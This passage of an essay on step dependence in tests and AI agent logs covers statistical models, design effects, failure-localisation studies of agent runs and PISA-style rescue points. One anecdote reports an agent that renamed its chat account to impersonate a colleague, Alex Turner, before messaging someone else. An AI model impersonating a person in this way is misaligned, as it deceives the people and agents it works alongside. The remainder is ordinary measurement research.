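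A strict step model can't explain the 8% in the example who failed step 1 and passed step 2. Noventa and colleagues allow for such cases by adding small chances of a lucky guess and a careless error. In one of their illustrations, the resulting model and a response-dependence model give the same proportions, to three decimal places, for all four combinations of pass and fail.

The remaining approach lets each step depend directly on earlier ones. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) traces this idea to work by Jannarone in 1986. Direct dependence changes what a step's difficulty means, a drawback that Balázs and De Boeck also find in testlet models. In the two-step example, proficiency equals the difficulty of step 2, which would normally mean a 50% chance of success. But 56% succeed, because more than half reach step 2 after passing step 1, which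 makes success more likely.

An antedependence model is a flexible version of the same approach. Each step depends on a fixed number of the steps just before it, and every link has its own strength. With one step of memory, the leftover part of a score, rᵢ, follows

rᵢ = φᵢrᵢ₋₁ + new random variation.

The coefficient φ can be large between the table and the injury rate and small between the comparison and the recommendation. *Bayesian Modeling of Local Item Dependence in IRT Testlet Data Using Antedependence Models* (2026) proposes a Bayesian approach of this type for tests made of testlets.

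A model that uses only the previous score can still miss the later effects of an error. If a wrong rate falls on the correct side of the threshold, the model predicts the test-taker's next score as if she had recovered, although she is about to write a recommendation that cites the wrong figures. Including earlier scores would help here, but the underlying problem is that the model tracks scores rather than the inherited state, which carries the error forward.

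### Four patterns compared

*Bayesian Network Models for Local Dependence Among Observable Outcome Variables* (Almond, Mulder and colleagues, 2006) tested whether the choice of model changes the conclusions about students. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from the variables its probabilities depend on. The study compared four network patterns for steps in the same task. Two add an unobserved variable called context, which stands for knowledge specific to the task. In the formulas below, c is the value of context.

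| Pattern | Probability of the answers at a given θ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No context | ∏ P(Xᵢ \| θ) | Ignores the dependence |
| Compensatory context | Σ P(c) ∏ P(Xᵢ \| θ, c) | Task knowledge can make up for low proficiency |
| Inhibitor context | The same, with c as a threshold | Without enough task knowledge, proficiency can't help |
| Compensatory cascade | P(X₁ \| θ) ∏ P(Xᵢ \| θ, Xᵢ₋₁), from i = 2 | Each step also depends on the one before |

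Almond and colleagues ran experiments with simulated and real data. They found that dependence could cause trouble during calibration, when they estimated the models' probabilities from data. Once calibration succeeded, all four patterns led to very similar inferences about the students. The pattern that ignores dependence was more stable than the compensatory context pattern and classified students about as accurately. The cascade seemed to capture relations that the others missed, and Almond and colleagues recommended further research on it.

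This supports using simple models, at least when the aim is to sort students into a few levels. Overcounted evidence often pushes a conclusion further in the direction it was already going, which inflates the stated confidence but leaves the classification unchanged. In the speed-limit task, treating the four wrong answers as independent greatly exaggerated the evidence for low proficiency, but counting only the choice of table put the student in the same category. However, all the students in the study took the task in the same form, so the finding doesn't show that the four patterns would agree about what happens after a rescue.

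### What the extra steps are worth

When steps depend on each other, a model that assumes independence overstates the test's precision because it attributes the extra correlation between steps to proficiency. The questions then seem unusually good at separating strong people from weak ones. Balázs and De Boeck warn that an adaptive test, which stops once its estimate looks precise enough, may therefore stop too early.

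Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each scenario has m observables, and every pair within a scenario has the same residual correlation ρ, the variance of the average score is larger than under independence by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If a test has ten scenarios with five observables each, and observables within a scenario have a residual correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 50 observables then provide about as much information as 23 independent ones (50/2.2), and the test's standard error is nearly one and a half times what a calculation that assumed independence would give.

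| Design, with ρ = 0.3 within scenarios | Observables | Design effect | Equivalent independent observables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 separate questions | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 scenarios of 5 | 50 | 2.2 | 23 |
| 10 scenarios of 10 | 100 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 20 scenarios of 5 | 100 | 2.2 | 45 |

Doubling the length of each scenario adds only about as much information as four independent observables, while doubling the number of scenarios doubles the total information. With a correlation of 0.3, ten scenarios of any length provide no more information than 10/0.3, or about 33, independent observables. The value 0.3 is illustrative, and the correlation in a real test has to be estimated from data.

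Evaluators of AI agents face the same problem when they average scores over checkpoints. If an agent passes all five checkpoints in six scenarios and none in the other four, its success rate is 60%. An evaluator who treats the 50 results as independent would get a standard error of about 7 percentage points and a 95% interval from 46% to 74%.

A clustered standard error treats each scenario as a unit. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each result and adds up the differences within each scenario, which gives +2 for each scenario passed and −3 for each one failed. The sum of their squares is 6 × 4 + 4 × 9 = 60. Dividing its square root by 50 gives a standard error of about 15 percentage points and an interval from roughly 30% to 90%. Ten independent results would give the same interval, which is appropriate because the other 40 results added no information. Even this interval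 is probably too narrow, because ten clusters are few for estimating a variance.

Running the agent three times on each scenario would produce 150 results, but an evaluator who wants to know how it would do on new scenarios of the same kind would still have only ten clusters. The extra runs would reduce the uncertainty from luck within a scenario, but they would not show whether these ten scenarios happened to be unusually easy.

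Clustering has the advantage that the evaluator doesn't need to know how the results within a scenario are related. The calculation uses only each scenario's total, so it works both when an error carries from one step to the next and when the steps share a cause of failure. For the same reason, it doesn't show which one made the results related.

### Symmetric clusters and directed cascades

A testlet model goes further than a clustered standard error because it attributes the dependence between steps to something about the person and the scenario that affects every step alike. It doesn't account for the order of the steps, so shuffling the columns of the score table doesn't change the model's fit, as long as each step keeps its own difficulty.

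In a cascade, the correlation between two steps can depend on how far apart they are. Suppose the two-step example is extended to four steps, and each step after the first succeeds with probability 0.8 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. Step 1 then has a correlation of 0.59 with step 2, 0.35 with step 3 and 0.21 with step 4. A testlet effect would make these three correlations about equal if the steps were of similar difficulty, so a decline with distance suggests a cascade. Some cascades don't show this decline. If every later step directly uses the table chosen at step 1, the last step may depend on that choice as much as the second does.

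The testlet model also gives too little weight to the first failure. When someone fails all four steps, it attributes the failures partly to the scenario and so gives each one less weight. But no earlier error could have affected the first step, choosing the table. A cascade model gives that failure full weight and discounts the later ones, because nearly everyone with the wrong table would have failed them too.

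Cascading errors can also violate the testlet model's assumption that a person's scenario effect is unrelated to proficiency. If more proficient people are less likely to choose the wrong table, they are also less likely to carry that error into later steps, so negative scenario effects fall mostly on less proficient people.

The two accounts differ most in what they predict a rescue point before step 2 would do in the two-step example. If the dependence came from a carried error, and a supplied table is as useful as one that people chose themselves, the success rate at step 2 should rise from 56% to 80%. If it came from half the group knowing about traffic data, the rate should stay at 56%. An analyst can't tell from the original scores which forecast is right, but could find out by supplying the table to a random half of the group.

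## Dependence observed in school tests and agent logs

School test scores and agent logs show how often failures occur together when nobody changes the task. They contain real mistakes, in roughly the proportions that people and agents make them. But an analyst has to infer why a later step failed, and an error carried over from an earlier step can produce the same scores as a single cause affecting both steps. Agent logs make this inference easier than test scores do, because they usually record the commands and messages passed from one step to the next.

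### Claims and explanations in a science test

In 2003, BioKIDS, a science-education project at the University of Michigan, gave 220 students a test that was mostly about biodiversity. Bao and Mislevy analysed two of its tasks and also published a version of the study with Gotwals as PADI Technical Report 14 (2006). The fly task shows four animals sorted into two groups. Students circle the group a fly belongs in and name two physical characteristics that justify the choice. In the tree task, students look at a graph of the animals in two zones of a schoolyard, pick the zone that most likely has a tree, and give a reason. On each task, students score 0 or 1 for the claim and 0, 1 or 2 for the explanation.

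Bao and Mislevy fitted two models to each task, one that assumes the explanation is equally hard whether or not the claim was right, and one that lets the explanation's difficulty depend on the claim. They compared each model's predictions with the number of students who received each of the six possible pairs of marks, and took a chi-square value above 15.09 as a sign of poor fit. They also varied the number of abilities in the models, since a missing ability can look like dependence.

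| Task and model | One ability | Two abilities (content, inquiry) | Five abilities (content, four inquiry skills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, independent | 8.1 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Fly, dependent | 6.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Tree, independent | 81.5 | 74.4 | 55.9 |
| Tree, dependent | 8.9 | 5.7 | 0.06 |

Chi-square values grow with the number of students. Dividing them by that number, here 220, and taking the square root removes this effect and gives Cohen's w, for which 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.5 is large. Under the model that assumes one ability and independence, w is 0.19 for the fly task and 0.61 for the tree task.

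Adding inquiry skill as a second ability greatly improved the fit of the whole test, so the questions measure more than one thing. But the tree task still fitted badly when the model had five abilities and assumed independence (w = 0.50). Leaving a general scientific inquiry skill out of the model therefore can't fully explain the misfit.

Bao and Mislevy suggest that the difference lies in what the claims require. A fly looks more like an insect than a spider, so students can put it in the right group without being able to say why. To pick the right zone for the tree, they have to know that squirrels and birds live in trees, and that fact is also the explanation. The shared cause would then be one piece of knowledge that earns both marks. The dependence could also come from a carried error, because a student who picks the wrong zone then has to defend it. The scores fit either account, but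 they show that two tasks with the same layout can differ greatly in dependence, so a designer can't estimate it from the format alone.

### Where errors enter an agent's run

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that an agent passes only if the computer's final state satisfies the tests. Seven models attempted 89 tasks through three scaffolds (the software that lets a model issue commands and see the results). The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind today's best. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. A language model drafted the labels, then two people independently reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels.

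The decisive error, which determined the eventual failure, had occurred by step 7 in half of the failed runs. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the annotators saw no recovery. Among runs that showed a visible sign of trouble, the first sign came at a median of about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

In one of these runs, the agent tried to move into a repository's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The mistake became apparent at step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that there was no repository there. Most of the commands in between were sound, much like the first test-taker's correct arithmetic with the wrong table in the speed-limit task.

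Wrong beliefs of this kind were common. In 58% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error but ignored, forgot or misread it. Another 33% failed because the agent lacked knowledge or skill, and most of the rest failed because of obstacles in the environment.

In this dataset, Zhao and colleagues marked the decisive error, which need not be the first. They chose it knowing how the run ended, and a mistake that the agent later repaired does not count. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly cites the dataset as showing that the first error typically came early.

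Wang and colleagues' own study comes closer to locating where the failures began. For 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions, they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from the public Who&When collection, this fault appeared at a median of 18% of the way through. Human labellers had already marked the decisive step in those 88 runs, and in 37 of them the fault came before that step. In these cases, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it.

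In 71 of the 95 runs, the fault first affected the material the agents were working from, such as a plan, notes or a belief about what a web page showed. Agents kept and reused the wrong material in 74 runs. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only 7.

Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, most often with a new plan or another attempt, but no response fully removed the wrong material. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and the problem then came back in a different form.

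An error can appear early in a run partly because the error itself made the run longer. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. If the run had ended sooner, the same mistake would have come proportionally much later in it.

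*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) relies less on a reader's judgment. The study restarted agents from successive points in 47 failed coding runs and tracked how the chance of success changed. The decisive step, where that chance dropped most, came a median of 28% of the way through the run. The point of no return came a median of 6 steps later, but in a quarter of the runs the chance of success fell slowly over 30 steps or more before reaching it.

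How early the first error comes depends on the kind of task. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs from four benchmarks for *AgentProcessBench*. On two sets of research questions, many runs went wrong at the first step, often because of a badly formed command. In τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer while following company rules, first errors tended to come later, often when the agent broke a rule or misread a new request.

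### How often agents recover

Recovery also varies between tasks. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) examined ordinary runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on τ²-bench and on BFCL-v3, which tests calls to software tools over several exchanges. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged which steps contained errors and whether the agent later recovered from them.

| Measure | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench |
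|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79% | 96% |
| Steps with an error | 16% | 29% |
| Erroneous steps later recovered | 19% | 17% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent corrected all of them | 18% | 3% |

The agent recovered from individual errors about equally often on both benchmarks, but on τ²-bench it almost never corrected all the errors in a run. More of its steps went wrong there, so a typical run probably had more errors to correct.

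The reliability of these figures depends on the judge's accuracy. Li and Cai averaged three evaluations, which reduces random variation but leaves any consistent bias in place. The nearest outside evidence of accuracy comes from Fan and colleagues, who tested 20 models against human labels on runs that included the same two benchmarks. The best matched the human label on 82% of steps and correctly identified the first error in 66% of runs. GPT-5.6 Terra was not among the 20 and may well do better.

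Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two models in detail, and both tended to label too many steps as correct. If GPT-5.6 Terra has the same tendency, the true error rates are higher than the table shows. The true recovery rate could be higher or lower, depending on how many of the missed errors the agent went on to fix. Human labels are also imperfect, since Fan and colleagues' annotators agreed on 89% of steps before discussing their differences.

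Zhao and colleagues report that in 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. This shows that errors are common even in successful runs, but it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to recover from a particular error. A run can succeed only if the agent repairs its serious errors or they turn out not to matter, so a sample of only successful runs overrepresents recovery.

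In the same study, error signals appeared at nearly the same rate in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but responded before recovery became impossible in only 37% of the failed runs. Failing agents may ignore warnings, but the gap may also reflect timing, because in many failed runs the first signal came after the point of no return, when a response could no longer count.

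### Testing for a constant failure rate

Ord's half-life model, which he later gave up, assumes a constant failure rate. It predicts that the longest tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time.

The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 differ widely from the prediction. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% length was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% length was 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. A constant failure rate with the same 50% length would give an 80% length of about 93 minutes. METR reads both lengths off a single fitted curve, so the low ratio means the curve falls more gradually than it would with a constant failure rate.

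Pooling easy and hard tasks could produce such a curve even if the failure rate never changed during any task. Suppose that, at every task length, the agent has a half-life of 10 hours on 70% of tasks and only 20 minutes on the other 30%. Its overall success rate after t minutes is

0.7 × 2^(−t/600) + 0.3 × 2^(−t/20).

This success rate falls to 80% at about 26 minutes and to 50% at about 4 hours 51 minutes, almost exactly METR's figures. The hard tasks account for most of the early failures. After they have failed, the easy tasks keep the success rate above 50% for hours.

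An agent that actually became more reliable as it worked could produce the same curve. The low ratio therefore rules out one constant rate for all tasks, but it leaves open whether the rate changes within a task. Chen and colleagues also say it is contested whether the time scale, meaning the time a person needs for a benchmark task, carries over to messier real work.

Unlike the curve, logs show when in a run the decisive error occurred. Many of these errors would come early even if the error rate were constant. If each step of a 27-step task carried a 4% chance of a decisive error, about 33% of runs would succeed, close to the 34% in Zhao and colleagues' data. Among the failed runs, the median decisive error would come at step 10. The observed median of 7 is earlier, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also explain that. The comparison is rough because real runs differ in length,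 but it suggests that early decisive errors are weak evidence that the first steps are especially risky.

### Which runs reach the late steps

Late steps appear only in runs that last long enough to reach them. In Fan and colleagues' data, the smallest of the five agents had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make more errors. An analyst who compared agents by their share of correct steps would overrate this agent, since that measure leaves out the steps it never attempted.

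The rules for ending a run can reverse the relation between length and failure. On τ²-bench, failed runs averaged 15.8 steps and successful ones 12.6, because struggling agents tended to keep trying. On BFCL, failed runs were shorter, at 9.6 steps against 11.5 for successful ones. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a rule that ends a round of interaction as soon as the agent does something other than call a tool. A statistical model that used length as a sign of difficulty would therefore make opposite mistakes on the two benchmarks.

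Zhao and colleagues expected 5,040 runs but left out 1,197 that ended abnormally or did not finish, mostly because of problems with the surrounding software. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of agents' own errors. But if runs on long or demanding tasks crash more often, the remaining logs underrepresent those tasks.

### Shared causes and labels that create dependence

Two faults in one run are not enough to show a cascade, because the first may not have caused the second. In 34 of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues found a second fault that was independent of the first and also contributed to the failure, so correcting the first might not have saved those runs. A hard task can also cause both an early mistake and a later one.

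Sometimes a failure starts outside the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 runs by one system and found that in 26 of them a content filter at the model's provider had cut off the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the evaluation software then supplied a final answer that no agent had given. The dataset's human annotators nevertheless blamed a different agent, usually the one browsing the web, for 21 of the 25 failures. Anyone who trusted those labels would conclude that browsing errors had carried through to the answer.

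Annotation rules can also build dependence into the data. Fan and colleagues told their annotators to mark a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier error, until the agent corrected that error or moved on to something unrelated. Under this rule, 48% of the steps in failed τ²-bench runs were wrong, compared with 8% in successful ones. Some of that gap comes from the rule, since a sensible action based on a bad result counts as an error. All four steps in the speed-limit task would be wrong under this rule, as they were under the answer key.

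The rule can still be useful for picking a good run. Fan and colleagues had language models use step labels to help choose the best of eight attempts at a research question. The strongest judge chose correctly 64% of the time with the rule and 51% without it. A weaker judge did slightly better without the rule, perhaps because it could not reliably tell which later steps depended on the error. However, the rule is a poor basis for estimating an agent's ability at each separate step.

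### Why the first error is hard to place

Studies that seem to look for the same step often define it differently. *AgentRx* (2026) marks the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) marks the earliest step at which a correct action, followed by correct work, would have turned failure into success. Taken literally, the second definition could include an early mistake that the agent later repaired, which the first would exclude. Some of the disagreement between studies about where errors begin may therefore come from their definitions rather than from how agents behave.

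Even with a fixed definition, automatic methods have trouble finding early errors. *TrajAudit* (2026) tested a system that diagnoses failed coding runs against human annotations. When the decisive error was in the first fifth of the run, the system found it only 19% to 26% of the time, depending on the language model it used. For errors near the middle, it succeeded 54% to 57% of the time. When the system chose the wrong step, that step came after the decisive error in 81% of cases, typically because the system picked the point where a flawed plan first appeared in the code. These late choices were off by an average of 14.5 steps.

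This bias makes cascades look shorter than they are and makes late steps look less dependent on early ones. If the error was in the plan at step 3 and the judge finds it in the code at step 17, the steps in between appear sound, although all of them inherited the mistake.

Judges do even worse when they can't see how the run ended. Zhao and colleagues gave a language model only the opening part of each run and asked whether the run was already past recovery. The model identified 18% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the task's main requirements. Most labels in these studies come from people or models that read the whole log. Seeing the whole run helps them find an error, but knowing that it failed may also make an ordinary decision look decisive.

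Showing that an error caused the later failures requires running the agent again without that error. Wang and colleagues instead asked their annotator, a language model, to judge from the logs alone whether returning the agents to their state just before the fault would have rescued the run. It estimated that this would have worked in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, it attributed the fault to the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agents would probably have made the same mistake again. If those judgments are right, a reset that doesn't also supply a correct result would fail to rescue most of these runs.

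## How tests of people reset or supply intermediate results

An analyst reading logs can only estimate what would have happened if someone had corrected an early mistake. Designers of school tests often build in the correction by writing the task so that a wrong answer at one step can't cause an error at the next. Their frameworks, scoring guides and released tasks are good evidence of what they did and why, but provide little evidence that it improved the test, because they usually don't include a version without the correction for comparison.

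### Teammates who bring the problem back

In its 2015 PISA assessment, the OECD tested about 125,000 students in 52 countries and economies on solving problems in a team. The student's teammates were computer simulations. They sent chat messages and acted on a shared screen, and the student responded by choosing a message from a short list or clicking in the work area. According to the OECD's *How does PISA measure students’ ability to collaborate?* (2017), the simulated teammates brought the problem back to the same state whatever the student chose, so every student faced the same decisions.

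Graesser, Kuo and Liao (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving in Assessments of Collaborative Problem Solving*, explain how the scripts do this. Each scenario is a fixed sequence of units, in which messages and events lead up to one scored decision by the student. The unit then ends with a teammate's remark, such as "We should do X, let's go on", or with an event, such as the news that a visitor has to fly home. The next unit starts from there. When the remark or event puts the team on the right course, it acts as a rescue point for any student who chose badly.

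In a released scenario called *The Visit*, the student and three teammates choose an outing for a group of foreign students. A teammate called Brad complains that all the options are boring and wants to go somewhere the visitors will enjoy. The credited reply agrees that the visitors should enjoy themselves but says the team should discuss their teacher's options first. A student who agrees with Brad gets no credit. Because the sequence is fixed, the team still goes on to the next scored decision instead of pursuing Brad's idea.

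Graesser chaired the expert group behind the test's framework, so the reasons he and his colleagues give are the designers' own. Standard scoring models require everyone to answer the same fixed set of questions. The framework also lists 12 skills, such as monitoring whether teammates do their jobs, and a free conversation might not call for all of them. If students worked with each other, an uncooperative partner could ruin a good collaborator's score.

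Students also had only an hour for four or five scenarios. Graesser, Foltz and colleagues (2018) note in *Challenges of Assessing Collaborative Problem Solving* that people who meet in an online chat often need five minutes or more to get acquainted before they start on the problem.

A fixed sequence also keeps the script manageable. If each turn offers four replies and every reply has lasting consequences, students can reach the fifth turn by 4⁴ = 256 routes and the twelfth by more than four million. If all routes rejoin after each turn, designers need to write each turn only once.

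### Twelve decisions in Xandar

The OECD's *CPS Xandar scoring guide* covers all 12 scored decisions in another released scenario. The student, Alice and Zach are a team in a quiz about the geography, people and economy of an invented country, Xandar. The guide rates the difficulty of each decision on a scale where the average across OECD countries is 500 and about two-thirds of students score between 400 and 600.

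The first two of the scenario's four parts are about planning. Readers can locate the rescue points by looking at what the team has already settled when each decision starts.

| Scored decision | Difficulty | Where the team stands at the next decision |
|---|---|---|
| Propose dividing the questions among the team | 524 | It has agreed to divide them |
| Propose that each person take one subject | 434 | It has agreed on one subject each |
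| Ask Alice and Zach why they both want "People" | 598 | Both have given their reasons |
| Suggest that Alice take "People", and check with Zach | 381 | Only "Geography" is unclaimed |
| Claim "Geography" | 537 | "Geography" belongs to the student |

The third row is the clearest case. A student who doesn't ask for reasons loses the mark, but Alice and Zach explain themselves anyway, because the student must next decide whose reason is better. Alice reads a lot about the subject, so the choice is easy. Without the rescue, students who hadn't asked would have to guess, and a wrong answer might only reflect their earlier failure to ask.

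Supplying the reasons also shows students who tried to settle the quarrel without asking that the reasons were useful, and they may remember to ask in a later scenario. The drop in difficulty from 598 to 381 doesn't measure this effect, because the two decisions call for different skills.

In the third part, the student must first click the "Geography" button, an easy task with a difficulty of 357. Then, before the student can try a question, an answer to the first geography question appears on the screen. The correct reply is that the student should answer the geography questions and that everyone should stick to the subjects they chose. This decision has a difficulty of 992, among the highest in the test. The OECD attributes this to the need to follow both the chat and the scorecard, and to the fact that the correct reply doesn't sound especially cooperative.

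The forced return may make the task harder for some students. Anyone who argued against dividing the work in the first part now has to defend an agreement that the script imposed. The script can put every team in the same position, but some students may not have understood or accepted how their team got there. Although the reset removes the dependence that comes from the state of the game, some dependence remains through each student's own understanding, so a student who misunderstood something in the first part can still lose marks in the third.

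This decision also addresses a basic limitation of rescued tasks in PISA. If the script repairs every mistake immediately, nobody can observe whether students would have noticed and repaired their own. The designers had a teammate break the agreement and scored whether the student put it right. The framework lists monitoring and repairing a shared understanding among its 12 skills, and a planted error gives every student the same chance to show it. However, noticing that a teammate has broken a plan differs from doubting one's own plan, and a student may be good at one and bad at the other.

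In the fourth part, students judge how the team is doing. The correct answer is that everything looks fine except "Economy", Zach's subject, where the team has no points. That answer can be correct for every student only if the scorecard looks much the same for everyone, however much they know about Xandar. The OECD's *PISA 2015 Results (Volume V)* (2017) states that the aim is to assess all of a student's responses to teammates throughout the scenario, not only how the team does in the quiz. Given that aim, it makes sense to protect later decisions from the effects of earlier ones. A test of whether students could lead a team to victory would need a scorecard that their decisions could change.

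### What comparisons with human partners measured

Critics have questioned whether simulated teammates are a fair substitute for people, and the OECD commissioned research on this from the University of Luxembourg. In one study, the researchers replaced one simulated teammate in four PISA scenarios with a person who chose from prepared messages. The difference in scores was statistically significant, but the OECD considered it too small to matter in practice.

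This comparison does not show what effect the forced return has. Both groups used prepared messages, so the human partner had little freedom to change the direction of the conversation. The result supports replacing equally restricted human partners with simulated ones.

In another comparison, some students did several tasks with a simulated partner and then two face to face with another person, where they could say what they liked. The OECD describes performance with the simulated partner as a moderately good predictor of performance with the human one. Scores from scripted tasks are therefore some guide to how students manage without a script to put them back on track. But the face-to-face tasks also replaced a menu of messages with free speech. A student might recognise a helpful message in a list but be unable to think of one, so the missing rescue is only one possible reason the prediction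 was not stronger.

Simulated partners did make a difference in a separate study that Graesser, Foltz and colleagues describe. Of 179 students aged 14 from the United States, Singapore and Israel, 136 worked with a simulated partner and 43 with a classmate. Those with a simulated partner scored higher on shared understanding, monitoring progress and giving feedback, but were not significantly better at solving the problem. They also had more disagreements, which may have given them more chances to show how they handle conflict. Their higher scores may therefore reflect more opportunity as well as better collaboration.

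To isolate the effect of the forced return, researchers would have to give students the same scenario and the same simulated partners, and randomly assign only some of them to have the forced return. Evaluators of AI agents can make a similar comparison more easily by restarting a run from a saved state. Without such a comparison, the good reliability that Graesser, Kuo and Liao report for a Taiwanese test built on the PISA framework is little evidence of what the forced return does to the test's quality, because reliability means only that scores are consistent. Giving everyone the same decisions should make scores more consistent whether or not it makes them better predictors of unaided teamwork.

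### Questions outside the scenario

The National Assessment Governing Board added stand-alone questions to NAEP's technology and engineering test. These questions don't change the scenarios, but they provide evidence about a student's ability that mistakes in a scenario can't affect.

The design effect from the section on statistical models gives an estimate of the gain. With an illustrative residual correlation of 0.3, a scenario with 12 measures provides as much information as 12/(1 + 11 × 0.3), or about 3, independent answers. Two short scenarios with six measures each provide as much as about 5 independent answers in total, and 12 unrelated stand-alone questions provide the full 12. Testlet models can account for the dependence after the test, but they can't recover information the test didn't collect.

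By 2018, the full test had 15 scenario tasks and 77 stand-alone questions. NCES's *Development of the Technology and Engineering Literacy (TEL) Cognitive Items and Instruments*, a technical page from the government statistics agency responsible for NAEP, explains how they were divided into sections. Each student answered two 30-minute sections. A section could consist of one long task, three ten-minute sets of stand-alone questions, or a short task with some stand-alone questions. Some students had only tasks, but none had only stand-alone questions.

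Those last students had only scenario-based tasks, with no stand-alone questions to offset the dependence within each scenario. This would be a serious flaw in a test that graded individuals. But NAEP reports results for groups, averaging these students with classmates who also had stand-alone questions, so the balance between tasks and questions matters across the whole sample.

A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. If 40% of students nationwide open the old table in the speed-limit task, and the scorer uses only the answer key, no more than about 60% will appear able to compute an injury rate. Stand-alone questions on rates could reveal the problem, because students would do much better on them than at step 2.

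According to NAEP's *Sample Scenario-Based Tasks and Discrete Questions*, the designers also made the tasks accessible so that all students could work through to the end. Designers can meet this goal by supplying a correct result before the next step or by writing the next step so that it doesn't need one.

### Locking an answer and revealing the correct one

NAEP's reading test replaces a student's poor notes with correct ones before the next question. A test that does this has to record and lock the student's answer before revealing the correct one. Otherwise, everyone could go back and copy the correct response, and the first question would measure nothing.

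In the speed-limit task, the test-taker who opened the old table would score zero for step 1 and then receive the current table. She would use it for steps 2 to 4, so she would never give the answers that the old table led to. If she does the arithmetic, the comparison and the writing as well as before, she finishes with three marks out of four. She gets fewer if she makes a mistake in the division or keeps to her first impression that the street is safe.

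How much the test reveals affects what later steps measure. Supplying only the table leaves all the arithmetic to her. Displaying "18 ÷ 30,000 × 10,000 = 6" after step 2 would protect step 3 just as well, but it would also show her how to compute a rate. If a later step asked for the rate on a second street, she could copy the method, and her mark there would be a weaker measure of what she knew before the test. A designer can limit this effect by showing the result without the working.

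Locking answers can also lower the score of someone who notices her own mistake. The second test-taker in the speed-limit example makes the same mistake but realises at step 3 that the table is out of date. If the test locks each answer and reveals nothing, she can still reopen the folder, find the right table and get steps 3 and 4 right. But her first two answers stay wrong, so she scores two out of four. If she could move freely between steps, she could correct both and score four.

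### Marking later work by its own starting point

Examiners who mark finished papers can't give a candidate the correct intermediate result to work from, but they can check whether later work follows correctly from the wrong one. Mark schemes often call this "error carried forward" in science and "follow-through" in mathematics. The International Baccalaureate, a school-leaving qualification taken in many countries, uses both terms.

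Under this rule, the first test-taker loses only the mark for choosing the table, because her later answers are all correct for the table she used. She scores three out of four for work that would earn zero against the answer key. These marks are for work she has already done, while after a reveal she would have to make a new attempt to earn them.

Test software can record which table a test-taker opened, but it needs a correct answer for every table in the folder. Writing those answers is simple with two tables and much harder in an open-ended task.

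Follow-through marks can also be too generous, as when a candidate uses the wrong table and it already lists the rate she was meant to calculate. International Baccalaureate mathematics examiners can award fewer marks when an earlier error makes the rest of a question much simpler. A candidate can also divide correctly but get an absurd result. If the table had a misprint, for example, she might calculate 12,000 injuries per 10,000 trips, which is more than one per trip. Someone who understood the figures would have stopped to check them.

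This kind of marking can't help when an error blocks the next step, because there is no later work to mark. Only a rescue point would let the candidate show what she can do on the later steps.

### Letting the consequences run

Some tests leave a candidate's mistakes uncorrected. The United States Medical Licensing Examination includes computer-based case simulations in which the candidate orders tests and treatments for a simulated patient and moves a clock forward. The patient's condition changes according to the illness and the candidate's decisions. If the candidate starts with the wrong treatment, the simulation doesn't supply the right diagnosis, and the patient may get worse.

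This lets examiners see whether a candidate recovers from a mistake. If the patient fails to improve, a good doctor will reconsider. Scoring can depend on which actions the candidate took and when, so a prompt change of course can earn more credit than a late one. It can also penalise harmful actions, which candidates would often not get the chance to take if the test corrected each decision immediately.

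A candidate who misses the diagnosis may never need to manage the correct treatment, so examiners can't tell from the record whether she would have done it well. The examination limits this problem by using several separate cases. Each new patient is a reset, so a mistake with one can't affect the condition of the next.

The speed-limit task could run in the same way. Suppose the city accepts the first test-taker's advice and leaves the limit alone. The simulation then moves forward a year and shows her a new injury count, well above the figure she relied on. This gives her a reason to doubt her table, which she didn't have in the original four-step version. If she finds the current data and changes her recommendation, she has recovered. If she blames the increase on bad weather, her answer shows that she explained away evidence against her figure, which neither a reveal nor follow-through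 marking would have shown.

### The same work under different rules

The two test-takers make the same first mistake, but only the second notices it without help. The gap between their final scores depends on the rule. The table shows results for the original task, without the extra year, if the folder stays open throughout.

| Rule | First test-taker | Second test-taker |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers marked against the key, free movement between steps | 0 out of 4 | 4 out of 4 |
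| Final answers marked with error carried forward | 3 out of 4 | 4 out of 4 |
| Each answer locked, nothing revealed | 0 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Step 1 locked, then the current table supplied | 0 for step 1, up to 3 for new attempts | 0 for step 1, up to 3 for new attempts |
| Pass or fail on the final recommendation, no rescue | Fail | Pass |

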